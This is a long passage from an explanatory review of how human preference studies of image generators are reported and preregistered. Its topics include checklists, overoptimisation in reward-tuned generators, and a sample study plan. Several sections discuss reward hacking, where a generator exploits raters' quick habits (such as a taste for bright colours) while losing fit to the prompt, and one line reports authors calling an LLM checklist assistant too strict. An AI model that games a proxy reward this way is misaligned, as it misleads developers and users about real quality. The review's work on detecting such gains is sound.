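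Ratings on Artificial Analysis have moved even more. Around June 2026, HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 ranked third, 10 points ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2. By September it was 104 points behind. The site may have changed its prompts or its method, or the newer model may have had too few votes at first. The site's published margins of error in September were about 8 points for each model, so chance in the voting is unlikely to explain a 114-point swing by itself.

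## Reporting standards, and the details they omit

Readers could settle many of these doubts about voting sites and ordinary studies if researchers published a few more details. Several teams have drawn up forms that list what a human evaluation should report. The forms cover raters and questions fairly well, but they include very little about how a team trained its generator, because their designers mostly had finished systems in mind.

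### What the forms ask for

Otani and colleagues followed their audit with a reporting template for text-to-image studies. Authors fill in the number of captions, the ratings per item, the number of different raters, the models compared, the type of rating and the qualities judged. They also report the recruitment platform, the raters' qualifications, the pay, the interface, the instructions and the agreement between raters. A sample paragraph adds the average number of tasks per rater, the median time per task and the hourly wage.

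The team filled in the template for its own main study, and the entries let a reader estimate the raters' workload and pay. The study used 1,000 captions and five sources of images (four generators and the real photographs), and 148 raters gave three ratings per image. That makes 15,000 ratings, or about 100 per rater. Each task paid five cents. If these raters took 25 seconds per task, as the Masters workers did in the screening experiment, they earned about $7.20 an hour, so they had some reason to hurry.

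The template still has gaps. An average of 100 ratings per rater could hide one person who gave 3,000. The template also has no fields for the source of the captions, the rule for choosing them, ties, seeds or confidence intervals.

For text generation, *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) goes much further. It has 45 questions, and authors answer 17 of them again for each additional quality that raters judged. One question covers how the team chose the items, with separate options for random selection by a script and selection by hand. Others cover statistical power, the exact wording that raters saw, how the team turned raw answers into scores, and whether any raters wrote the paper or knew its authors. According to *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), authors can answer most of the datasheet's questions before they run the study.

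The datasheet would need only small changes for image studies, but it has no question about ratings per item. Authors report how many items at least one person judged and how many raters there were in total. With 100 items and ten raters, those answers would be the same whether each rater judged ten items or all 100, so a reader could not work out the design effect.

Conference checklists are shorter. The 2026 checklist of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has one question on crowdsourcing, which covers the full instructions, screenshots and pay, and another on risks to participants and ethics approval. The Responsible NLP checklist, which the main language-processing conferences use, adds recruitment, consent and the raters' demographics.

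| Detail | Otani and colleagues' template | Human Evaluation Datasheet | Responsible NLP checklist | NeurIPS checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | Yes | Yes | General question on data | No |
| How the team chose the items | No | Yes | No | No |
| Number of raters | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ratings per item | Yes | No | No | No |
| Agreement | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Recruitment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
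| Pay | Yes | Only whether raters were paid | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attention or quality checks | No | Yes | No | No |
| Uncertainty or significance | No | Yes | General question on results | General question on results |

An author could therefore answer "yes" to every relevant question on either conference checklist and still leave out the number of raters, the number of ratings per item and how well the raters agreed. *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments* (2021), which also offers a checklist, treats every unreported design choice as a possible source of variation in the results.

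A file of raw votes, labelled by rater and prompt, would supply the information for several rows of the table. *Evaluating NLG systems* (2023) recommends archiving individual ratings and reporting results for different subsets of the inputs. Subset results would have shown, for example, whether a gain came mostly from portraits.

### Protocols that also set the procedure

Zhang and colleagues' 2024 video protocol covers how to run a study as well as what to report. It has six questions with fixed wording, each with points for raters to consider. To judge how well a video fits the prompt, raters check whether it shows the right kinds and numbers of objects in the right style. Zhang and colleagues also promised to release the code for their interface, which no paper they surveyed had done.

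The protocol replaces the win rate with a model that treats ties as a separate outcome. Each generator gets a score, here a and b, and one number, θ, sets how common ties are:

P(A wins) = a / (a + θb)

P(B wins) = b / (θa + b)

The remaining probability is the probability of a tie. If θ is 2 and the generators are equally good, each wins a third of the time and they tie a third of the time. If A's score is twice B's, A wins 50% of the time, B wins 20%, and 30% are ties. A paper could report that result as a win rate of 50%, 65% or 71%, depending on how it counted ties, even though the scores would be the same.

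The protocol can also save money by skipping comparisons. Raters begin with 200 pairs whose two outputs score almost the same on automatic measures. Software then updates the generators' scores in batches, skips pairs whose generators have very different scores, and stops when the ranking has stayed the same for several batches. Raters judged an average of 1,068 pairs instead of 2,000, and the ranking did not change. But most of the skipped pairs involved Gen2, the clear leader, so its score was much less certain than the others. The method therefore works well for a team that wants a ranking, but a team that wants to claim a particular win rate needs the skipped comparisons.

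*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) criticises Otani and colleagues' protocol for having no attention checks and for giving inexperienced researchers too little help with rater filters and statistics. It also objects that the protocol makes the eligibility rules public, which can tempt people to misreport who they are.

Their own framework is for a different task. Raters look at photographs, some of which a program has altered to fool an image classifier, and say how sure they are that each one is real or modified. Before starting, they must pass a colour-vision test and pick out the altered photograph in at least five of six pairs. Six of the 106 images in the main task are attention checks. Three are badly distorted photographs, and three contain a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Anyone who fails two of the six checks counts as inattentive.

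In the first experiment, the team invited 128 people and kept 74. Before the main task, 17 people failed the colour-vision test, although the recruitment site had already screened people by asking about colour blindness, and 16 failed the comprehension test. Only five failed the attention checks during the task. The team wants papers to report how many people they filtered out, a detail that Otani and colleagues' template does not include.

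The criticism about attention checks seems fair, and an image study could easily add some. But most pairs in a preference study have no right answer, and a team that removes raters for choosing the "wrong" picture in such a pair is filtering them by taste. An explicit instruction to click on the left image avoids this.

The complaint about public eligibility rules matters less for readers. Workers can misreport their first language to get a job, but they can't give themselves Masters status. A team can also hide its rules from workers during the study and publish them afterwards.

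The equivalence test that Fazlija and colleagues used would also be useful in reward tuning. An ordinary test that finds no significant loss of fit to the prompt doesn't show that tuning did no harm. An equivalence test instead starts by assuming that the two versions differ by more than a tolerable amount, and requires evidence against that assumption. Fazlija and colleagues set that amount at 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

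Tuning can also improve fit, so a team only needs to rule out a loss. If the team would accept a win rate on fit as low as 47%, and the true rate is 50%, it would need about 1,700 independent votes for an 80% chance of ruling out a rate below 47%.

### Whether checklists change what authors disclose

NLP researchers have the best data on reporting, because their conferences have used checklists since 2020. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 checklists from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors reported eight of ten details more often than an earlier team had found in 50 papers from 2018. The rates then hardly changed across the four conferences.

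That comparison probably makes the checklist look better than it is, because the later figures come from authors describing their own papers. Authors said that 38.8% of NeurIPS submissions in 2019 included code, but at least one reviewer confirmed this for only 27.7%. If authors overstated the later figures by the same proportion, a true rate of 50% would be reported as 70%. Part of the increase could therefore come from the switch to self-reporting.

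*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers. The model's extractions agreed with a human reference set about as well as people agreed with each other (alpha 0.61 against 0.59). The share of tasks with a stated number of raters rose from 49.5% in 2018–2021 to 68.4% in 2022–2025, after the Responsible NLP checklist was introduced, but the share with a stated number of raters per item fell from 68.9% to 63.2%.

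The checklist has no question about either number, so it is hard to credit it directly with the increase. It may have made authors more open in general, or their reporting may have changed for other reasons. The fall is small enough that a different mix of papers could explain it, but there is no sign of progress on the detail that readers of image studies most need.

The clearest evidence of box-ticking comes from EMNLP 2025, which published its papers' checklists. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) collected 73,922 answers from them. Authors who answer "no" to a relevant question are supposed to explain why. Of 2,074 such answers in the main track, about 45% had either no explanation (213) or an explanation of ten words or fewer (721).

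Length is a crude measure of an explanation's quality, since "The three authors rated all the images without pay" is only nine words but is enough to explain a missing wage. Contradictory answers are harder to excuse. In 281 of the 1,809 main-track checklists (15.5%, though the paper's abstract gives 6%), authors said a whole section did not apply and then answered "yes" to a question within it. In 77 of these, the section was the one on human raters. Jinnath and Zhao also found few "yes" answers in that section, but this doesn't show that authors were hiding anything, because many papers have no human raters.

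Software might catch some of these errors before submission. NeurIPS tried an AI checklist assistant in 2024, and *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) reports that over 70% of the authors surveyed said they would change their paper or their answers because of it. Of 52 authors who described problems, 20 said the assistant was inaccurate and 14 said it was too strict. The trial could not show that the assistant caused any changes in the papers.

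None of these studies compared similar papers with and without a checklist. The most plausible reading is that a checklist helps authors remember details they are willing to report, but is much less effective at getting them to report details they would rather omit.

### Cost, page limits and box-ticking

Page limits are no longer much of an excuse for omitting details, though authors who object to longer reporting forms often have a point. NeurIPS (2026) allows nine pages of main text, excluding appendices and the checklist. NeurIPS (2021) raised the limit from eight pages to nine when it introduced the checklist.

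Most of the missing details, such as how many people rated each pair, take almost no effort to report because the team already has them. New ratings cost money, though often less than one might expect. In Fazlija and colleagues' task, participants rate 106 images in about 18 minutes. At the base rate of £9 an hour, each participant earns £2.70, or about 2.5p per image. Pairwise comparisons that need more thought cost more, as in the gesture study.

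The most serious objection is box-ticking, because the evidence supports it. Jinnath and Zhao suggest blocking contradictory answers and setting a minimum length for explanations. Blocking contradictory answers is sensible, but a minimum length would probably just produce longer empty explanations. Replacing "Did you report the number of ratings per item?" with "How many ratings did each item receive?" would help more. The number could still be wrong, but it would be specific, and readers could check it against the total number of votes and the pay.

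Stricter enforcement would lead more authors to tick "yes" falsely if a "no" could get their paper rejected. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the language conferences, rejects papers without review if they systematically fail to point to the relevant sections or give reasons. NeurIPS rejects papers that lack a checklist, but generally not for a "no" answer, because the organisers wanted to reward openness. Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the answers to make authors more accountable. EMNLP 2025 did publish them, and authors still gave those empty explanations, so publication isn't enough unless someone reads the answers.

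### Training details that no form asks for

Even a perfectly completed form would not tell a reader whether a gain could be overoptimisation. None of the forms and protocols described here has a question about any of the following:

- whether prompts in the human study also served to train the reward model or the generator
- whether the study's raters came from the same pool as the reward model's raters, or followed the same instructions
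- how the team chose the checkpoint
- how far training went
- how people judged earlier checkpoints

Mei and colleagues' 20 criteria don't include these details either. The omission is understandable, because the datasheet's designers wanted to describe the evaluation of a system that already existed, and so its five questions about the system cover only its input, output, task and languages. But when a team tunes a generator on predicted human choices, training and evaluation are no longer separate.

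A few existing checklist questions come close to covering checkpoint selection. The NeurIPS checklist covers training settings, how authors chose them, and whether the whole project used more computing than the published experiments, for example because of failed runs. The older language checklist that Magnusson and colleagues studied includes the number of training and evaluation runs and the criterion for choosing between settings. A careful author might mention the checkpoint in answer to one of these questions, but an author could also truthfully answer "yes" to all of them without saying that the team had tried twenty checkpoints on human raters and kept the best.

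A reward model usually predicts choices best on prompts like those it was trained on, so if the human study reuses training prompts, the gain may be larger than users would see with their own prompts. A team can count exact matches in minutes, though near copies, such as the same prompt with "4k" added, take a little more work to find.

When a human evaluation shares raters or instructions with the reward model's training data, raters may approve of a high-scoring picture only because they share the habits that the model learned. The paper on tuning Stable Diffusion 2 with ImageReward disclosed such an overlap in instructions, although none of the reporting forms would have required it.

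Readers need to know the rule used to choose the checkpoint and the number of candidates. The number of steps is not enough to describe the length of training, because some methods change a generator much more per step than others. Reporting the reward before and after tuning would help, as would reporting the KL divergence. Of the five details, only the judgements of earlier checkpoints require new ratings.

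The next table sets out how these and the more familiar details bear on the four explanations of a reported gain.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Disclosures that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | The gain holds for new prompts and seeds, for attentive raters and for people outside the original group | Results on unused prompts, for each question, and from a second group of raters |
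| Chance | The gain tends to shrink or vanish when new raters judge new items | Number of prompts, ratings per item, votes per rater, agreement and ties, or the raw votes |
| Selection of prompts or checkpoints | The gain shrinks on prompts the team did not pick, or in new votes on the chosen checkpoint | Source of the prompts and rule for choosing them, overlap with training prompts, seeds, number of checkpoints tried and rule for choosing one |
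| Training that exploits raters' habits | The reward keeps rising while careful raters see no further gain or a loss, and the gain is largest among raters like the reward model's | Source and instructions of both sets of raters, length of training, human results at earlier checkpoints, results from a second group |

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A team tunes a generator for 1,500 steps and saves three checkpoints. It compares each one with the original generator on 600 prompts that it did not use in training.

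Two groups of raters judge the pairs. The first are crowdworkers recruited and instructed in the same way as the reward model's raters. The second come from another site, see larger pictures and must wait 15 seconds before answering. Each group gives one vote per question on each pair, and nobody judges more than a few pairs, so the votes are close to independent. The original generator's average reward is 0.30.

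| Step | Average reward | Overall preference, first group | Fit to prompt, first group | Overall preference, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.42 | 58% | 54% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 58% | 49% | 53% |
| 1,500 | 0.63 | 58% | 44% | 50% |

Each percentage is the tuned generator's win rate, with a 95% interval of about 4 points either way. A typical paper would report only the 58% at step 1,500, and could add that the reward had more than doubled. Readers would have no reason to suspect a problem, because chance can't plausibly explain the 58% and the prompts were new.

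The other columns are less favorable to the tuned generator. At step 1,500, raters in the first group think the original generator's pictures fit the prompt better, and the interval for that result (40% to 48%) excludes 50%. They still prefer the tuned pictures overall, presumably because those pictures have become attractive enough to make up for the poorer fit. The second group sees no gain. The two groups differ by 8 points, with an interval of roughly 2 to 14, so this difference is also unlikely to be due to chance.

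On this evidence, the step-500 checkpoint is the best choice. It does as well as the others on overall preference in the first group and is the only one with a clear gain on fit or with the second group. Training for another 1,000 steps raised the reward by 0.21 but did not improve anything that people judged.

The second group differed from the first in both recruitment and viewing time, so the team can't tell which difference affected the results. Two checkpoints that each beat the original 58% of the time may not be equally good, because people may prefer them for different reasons. Comparing the pictures from steps 500 and 1,500 directly would show whether one is better. The team should also choose its second group before seeing any results, since a team that tries several groups can usually find one that agrees with it.

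The three checkpoints and two groups need 3,600 comparisons. At the rate Nagy and colleagues paid, they would cost about £756 before fees, or somewhat more if the extra question and the wait slow raters down. A team with less money could drop the step-1,000 checkpoint and save a third of the cost.

### If preference is the goal

A developer could reply that nothing went wrong in this example, because the first group still prefers the tuned generator, the point of the training was to please people, and a generator can't please people too much.

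This isn't a good reply, because the 58% measures only quick choices by one group in answer to one question, usually with one picture per prompt. It is also a proxy for what people want from a picture, though a closer one than the reward score. Someone who picks the glossier of two street scenes after five seconds may notice, when about to print it on a poster, that the bicycle they asked for is missing. If they would then change their choice, the training has improved the picture's chances in the test without giving them a picture they would rather have.

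Researchers can also mistake a real gain for reward hacking. Several of the training studies treat over-saturated colours as a sign of reward hacking, mostly because the researchers themselves disliked the pictures. If raters can look at the same pictures for as long as they like, alongside the prompt and the alternative, and still prefer the bright ones, the gain is real for those raters. Calling it overoptimisation would only substitute the researchers' taste for the raters'.

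A team can test this by having the same raters judge some of their pairs again, with larger images and no time pressure. If the win rate stays near 58%, raters hold the preference on reflection. If it drops to 50%, the preference depended on the time pressure. Giving raters more time is safer than giving them more guidance, which can teach them what the researchers like.

Choices that raters make after careful thought are still only a measurement, and a team that trained on them for long enough could probably overoptimise for them too. The final test should therefore use different raters or different questions from the training, and preferably both.

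How much these details matter depends on what the paper claims. In the invented example, it is true that "crowdworkers prefer our pictures at a glance", but the second group's results contradict the broader claim that "people prefer our pictures". The narrower claim may be enough for some developers. If a generator makes thumbnails for a video site, most people will only glance at its pictures, so a quick vote measures something very close to the developer's goal.

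## Preregistration

Reporting forms record what a team did but not when it decided to do it, so a team can fill in every form truthfully and still leave readers unsure about its result. Suppose a new generator wins 165 of 300 votes, or 55%, which chance could explain. The team then notices that one rater answered very quickly and drops that rater's 30 votes, only 10 of which went to the new generator. The result is now 155 of 270, or 57.4%, which is statistically significant. The paper reports the exclusion, but readers can't tell whether the team would also have dropped an equally fast rater who favoured the new generator.

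Preregistration would let readers check whether a team chose its exclusion rules before seeing the data. The team publishes or deposits a dated plan before collecting votes, naming the prompts, checkpoints, questions and exclusion rules. If the team later excludes answers given too quickly, the exclusion is fair if the plan contains a minimum answering time. Otherwise, readers know that the team made the rule after seeing the data.

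A preregistered plan also specifies which result is the main one. A team that asks four questions about each of three checkpoints gets 12 win rates. If the tuned generator were no better than the original and the 12 results were independent, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one significantly favoured it. Answers to different questions tend to be correlated, which lowers the risk, but a paper that picks the best of the 12 as its main finding still overstates its evidence.

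### Plans and registered reports

Preregistering a study takes little time. Sites such as the Open Science Framework and AsPredicted store the plan with a time stamp, and researchers can keep it private until they publish. The AsPredicted form has eight questions on topics such as the hypothesis, analysis, exclusions and sample size. Researchers may depart from the plan if they report the change and the reason.

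A registered report goes further than preregistration because a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect any data. If the reviewers approve it, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. A team that has only preregistered can still leave a disappointing study unpublished, or have it rejected for showing no gain. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* launched registered reports in 2013, and over 300 journals now offer them.

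The *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023) recommends results-blind review for research on search and recommendation systems. Reviewers first judge a finished paper with the results hidden. This stops them from favouring positive results but, unlike preregistration, leaves authors free to choose their analysis after seeing the votes.

### Proposals and trials in machine learning

In 2021, *Preregistering NLP Research* found only four papers in the main archive of language-processing research that mentioned preregistration, and only two of those shared a plan of their own. It lists preregistration questions for different kinds of study. Those about error analysis would suit image studies well because they cover how the team will sample outputs and measure the judges' reliability, how many judges there will be, and whether they are trained.

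The paper also suggests preregistering just the human evaluation of a model's output. For image generators, this is probably the best place to start. Most machine-learning experiments reuse public data that the researchers may already have explored, which makes it hard to prove that they planned the analysis first. A human study collects new votes, so nobody can know the result before voting starts.

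*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes registering in two steps. Before training, researchers write down the question, the data, the measure of success and the models they will compare against. After training but before the final test, they record the finished model, say whether they have already looked at the test data, and list any changes to the first plan. This suits reward tuning, because a team can't describe its final checkpoint before training it.

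Hofman and colleagues tried the form with six PhD students in individual 90-minute sessions. Each student filled in the form, built a model that predicted teenagers' depression from survey answers, and then gave an interview. Several had to be reminded to commit to one option instead of listing alternatives. Five of the six saw benefits in the procedure. But when asked what they would do if the test result disappointed them, three described going back to the test data, which the procedure is meant to prevent. Six students in one session each can't show how well the form works in practice, but the exercise suggests researchers need some training to use it properly.

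Machine-learning conferences have tested the more demanding format. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop* describes a small trial in computer vision in 2019, a pilot at NeurIPS in 2020 and a full review cycle in 2021. Authors submitted papers without results, and reviewers judged the argument and the proposed experiments. Hofman and colleagues point out that these were really registered reports. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* lists 23 papers from the 2020 pilot. Two are about generating video, but none of the titles mentions text-to-image generation or human raters.

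### Results in other sciences

Evidence about the effects of preregistration comes mostly from psychology and neighbouring fields. *Preregistration in practice* summarises three earlier comparisons in psychology and adds a new one. *Registered reports* and *Study preregistration* examine parapsychology, which investigates claimed abilities such as telepathy and adopted both practices unusually early. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* reviews research linking brain measurements to psychological traits.

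| Comparison | Measure | Registered | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, registered reports only | Positive results | 44% | 96% |
| Psychology, both kinds of registration, first comparison | Positive results | 64% | 79% |
| Psychology, both kinds of registration, second comparison | Positive results | 48% | 66% |
| Parapsychology, registered reports | Significant tests | 8.4% of 131 | 28.4% of 232 |
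| Parapsychology, preregistered studies | Significant hypotheses | 16% of 100 | 46.6% of 204 |
| Brain association studies, preregistered | Studies with at least one significant effect | 80.8% of 26 | 97.1% of 489 |

The parapsychology results are especially informative because most scientists think the claimed abilities don't exist. If they are right, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance. The figure for registered reports is 8.4%, with an interval of 4.0% to 16.8%, which includes 5%. The figure for other papers is far too high for chance, as expected if researchers chose their analyses or decided what to publish after seeing the results.

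The evidence is more mixed for preregistration without a journal's promise to publish. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 matched studies that were not preregistered, and did not find fewer positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors among the preregistered ones. The brain review found fewer significant results among preregistered studies but no difference in sample size (medians of 95 and 101 people). Only 26 of its 515 studies were preregistered.

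None of these comparisons assigned researchers to register or not, so some of the differences may come from who registers and what they choose to test. Researchers might use registered reports for ideas they consider doubtful, which would produce more negative results even if the format had no effect. The format does not seem to lower the quality of papers. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared registered reports with ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports more rigorous, and the ordinary papers did not score higher on any of 19 criteria.

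Registered reports would therefore probably reduce the number of preference gains that image papers report. Preregistration alone might too, but mainly if reviewers and readers compare the plans with the papers.

### Preregistered studies from 2026

When a language model labels the data, ordinary preregistration can't stop a researcher from secretly trying many prompts and settings before registering the one that gives the desired answer. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the whole procedure and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards, since nobody can have tested that model in advance.

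They tried this on two questions with known answers: what share of peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (presumably none), and how often people ate less on the second of two ordinary days (about half the time). They counted an estimate of 3% or more on the first question, or 53% or more on the second, as a false effect. Across successive model releases, 17 of 23 false effects on the first question disappeared on the next model, as did 32 of 44 on the second. The team registered its own test on 25 March 2026, and six of seven false effects disappeared on the first eligible model, which came out six days later.

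Chance explains much of this. On the food question, an unbiased model judging 100 pairs of days would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so roughly 69% of lucky results should disappear in any fresh test, and the observed figure was 73%. New food diaries might therefore have worked about as well as a new model.

Image researchers can use the same idea without waiting for a model by testing on prompts people write after the registration date. A team that uses a language model to judge its images could also follow the original proposal and commit to using the next suitable model as the judge.

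*Faithful Where You Look* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang of the Pref-GRPO paper) shows how preregistration works when things go wrong. The study gave four video generators photographs of Tokyo shopfronts and checked whether the text in the videos matched the photographs. The generators usually preserved the main shop sign, but between 36% and 54% of the other checkable text regions had no counterpart in the photograph. Wang committed fifteen plans during the project.

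The first plan for measuring text around the sign used software to read the words. It included a control, a zoom into the original photograph made without a generator, so that any errors had to come from the measure itself. On the control, the measure found an error rate 6 points higher around the sign than on it. The gaps for the two generators were 5 points and 1 point. Wang withdrew the measure, as the registered rule required. Without the control and the rule, the 5-point gap could easily have been published as a finding.

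A replacement measure, which detected text regions without reading them, worked in Tokyo but failed its control on photographs from London. Wang revised it and checked it on other photographs before using it. In the next London test, each generator had to show a gap of at least 20 points, and one reached only 19.8. Few readers would have objected to rounding this up to 20, but the plan did not allow rounding, so Wang counted it as a failure. Wang then registered a second round with new photographs and ruled out a third round. Both generators passed the second round, and the paper reports both the initial failure and the later success.

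The study has weaknesses that planning could not fix. Only two people rated the images, and one of them was Wang. The dates of the plans come from the version history of the project's files, which is weaker evidence than an outside registry's timestamp because authors can alter the history of files they control.

In the materials science paper *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered evaluations that image researchers could copy almost directly. They trained a reward model on experts' choices between crystals and used it to steer a diffusion model that designs new ones. The evaluations, with 1,885 pairs in total, compared the original generator with altered versions. Two tested steered versions, and the third, with 644 pairs, tested versions retrained directly on the experts' choices.

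Both crystals in a pair came from the same starting noise, which is also possible with pictures. The rater did not know which generator had made which crystal, the software randomised which one appeared on the left, and some pairs appeared twice without the rater being told. Nobody looked at any results until all the votes had been collected. The plan excluded ties from the main result but also required a second analysis that counted each tie as half a win.

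In the third evaluation, the steered generator won 150 of 231 decisive votes, or 65%. Counting the 98 ties as half wins gives 60%. The team had named this generator as the primary comparison before there were any results, so readers know that it didn't pick the main result afterwards. But a single rater, who was also an author, cast all the votes, so the 65% measures only one person's judgement.

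### A plan for a reward-tuned generator

The following plan is for an imaginary team that will tune a generator for 1,500 steps, using a reward model trained on crowdworkers' choices. The team registers the plan before training begins.

| Part | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | People who take time to look prefer the tuned generator's pictures to the original's. |
| Prompts | A script draws 1,300 prompts at random from those that users of a public image site submit in the week after registration. It first removes copies and near copies of training prompts. The team uses 300 to choose a checkpoint and 1,000 for the final test. |
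| Pictures | Each generator makes one picture per prompt, from the same starting noise. If a safety filter blocks either picture, the team uses the next prompt and reports how often this happened. |
| Raters | Group A comes from a general recruitment site, sees large pictures and must wait 10 seconds before answering. Group B matches the reward model's raters in recruitment and instructions. Neither includes authors or people who rated the reward model's training data. |
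| Questions | Which picture do you prefer overall? Which fits the prompt better? Which has fewer visible faults, such as extra fingers or merged objects? Raters must choose on the first question. On the others they may answer "no difference", which counts as half a win. |
| Checkpoint rule | Group A compares steps 500, 1,000 and 1,500 with the original on the 300 prompts. The checkpoint with the highest overall win rate goes to the final test. If two are level, the earlier one goes. |
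| Primary outcome | The chosen checkpoint's overall win rate against the original, in group A, on the 1,000 test prompts. |
| Exclusions | Two extra pairs tell the rater which side to click. The team replaces anyone who gets either wrong and excludes nobody else. |
| Control | Each rater in group A also judges a pair in which one picture has an obvious fault. If fewer than 80% choose the clean picture on the question about faults, the team withdraws that question. |
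| Overoptimisation | If the chosen checkpoint is not the last, group A also compares those two on the test prompts. The team will report overoptimisation if the last checkpoint has the higher average reward but raters prefer the earlier one overall, with a 95% interval that excludes 50%. |
| Difference between groups | Group B compares the chosen checkpoint with the original on the test prompts. If its win rate is significantly higher than group A's, the team will report that the gain depends partly on who judges and how. |

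The sample size depends on the smallest gain worth detecting, here a win rate of 55%. For 80% power, the number of independent votes needed is:

[(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

Each rater judges five pairs in any one comparison. If the correlation between one person's votes is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.2, and the team needs about 940 votes. The team plans to collect 1,000, with one vote per prompt.

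Choosing the checkpoint on separate prompts prevents a lucky score at that stage from inflating the final result. With only 300 prompts, a checkpoint with a true win rate of 55% will score higher than one with a true win rate of 58% nearly a quarter of the time. The team would then release a slightly worse generator, but its reported win rate would still be fair. After choosing, the team should add the checkpoint's name and a digital fingerprint of the file to the registration, as in the second step Hofman and colleagues propose.

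Suppose group A's true win rates matched those of the careful raters in the last section's invented example (56%, 53% and 50%). The rule would probably select step 500, which should beat step 1,500 in about 56% of direct comparisons. The final test would detect that preference about 93% of the time.

The plan is less suited to showing that quality has merely levelled off. If the two checkpoints come out even, the interval will extend about 3.4 points either way, so the later one could still be slightly better. Ruling out a 3-point improvement would take about twice as many votes. The team should report an even result as inconclusive, not as evidence that training was safe. The comparison between groups can reliably detect only gaps of about 7 points or more.

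The study needs up to 3,900 comparisons. At the rate paid in the gesture study, they would cost about £820 before fees. The total would be somewhat higher, because raters in short sessions also need paid time to read the instructions.

### Objections

Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) give the most thorough criticism in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, which presents both sides as a dialogue. They mostly have in mind plans that reviewers must approve, so some of their objections apply more to registered reports than to a plan saved in a dated file.

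Preregistering an unreviewed plan causes hardly any delay, which answers the objection that the field moves too fast. Waiting months for reviewers, however, could leave a team testing last year's generator. The file names of Wang's fifteen plans are dated from 1 to 16 October 2026. A team worried that a better rival will appear can register a rule for choosing the model to compare against, such as the highest-ranked public model on the day the team generates the pictures. Thomas and colleagues recommend making such rules precise enough that an outsider could apply them.

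Much good research is exploratory, and nobody could have planned it. Søgaard and colleagues worry that if preregistration becomes a mark of quality, supervisors will steer students towards safe hypotheses. That could happen if conferences required preregistration for every paper. But a team can try hundreds of reward models and training settings first, and preregister only the human study at the end. If they then find something unexpected in the votes, they can report it as exploratory.

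Søgaard and colleagues would require preregistration only where a false result could do serious harm, as in medical or legal applications. Elsewhere, they argue, other researchers can easily repeat the work and so soon correct mistakes. I don't think this holds for image preference studies, since no one is known to have directly repeated one. Compulsory preregistration would still be excessive for a paper in which the human study is a minor addition. It makes more sense when the paper's main result is that people prefer the images.

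Vague plans are a more practical problem. A plan to "exclude careless raters" lets the team decide, after seeing the votes, who was careless. Even detailed plans have gaps. Wang registered a limit of 20% for one check, but the two raters' answers gave 29% and 17%, and the plan had no rule for combining them. Wang reported both figures, which is the right response to a gap. A team can find many gaps beforehand by writing its analysis program and running it on made-up votes.

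A team could also run the study privately, see that it worked, and then register it as if it were new. *Preregistering NLP Research* accepts that no registry can stop this kind of fraud. An honest pilot is fine if the final study uses new prompts and new votes, because luck in the pilot then won't affect the final result. Using prompts that people write after the registration date makes cheating harder, since the team can't have collected votes on them earlier. New prompts don't stop a team from registering five studies and publishing only the best one. A public registry at least lets readers look for the other four, and a registered report commits the journal to publishing the result.

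Finally, preregistration can't fix a bad measure. Hofman and colleagues note that researchers can preregister a measure that poorly predicts success in real use. A team could register a study in which hurried raters glance at one picture per prompt, follow the plan exactly, and find a solid preference for a generator that has learned to make its images brighter. A plan guards against this only if it includes a test that the measure can fail, such as Wang's control or, as in the plan above, pairs with an obvious fault.
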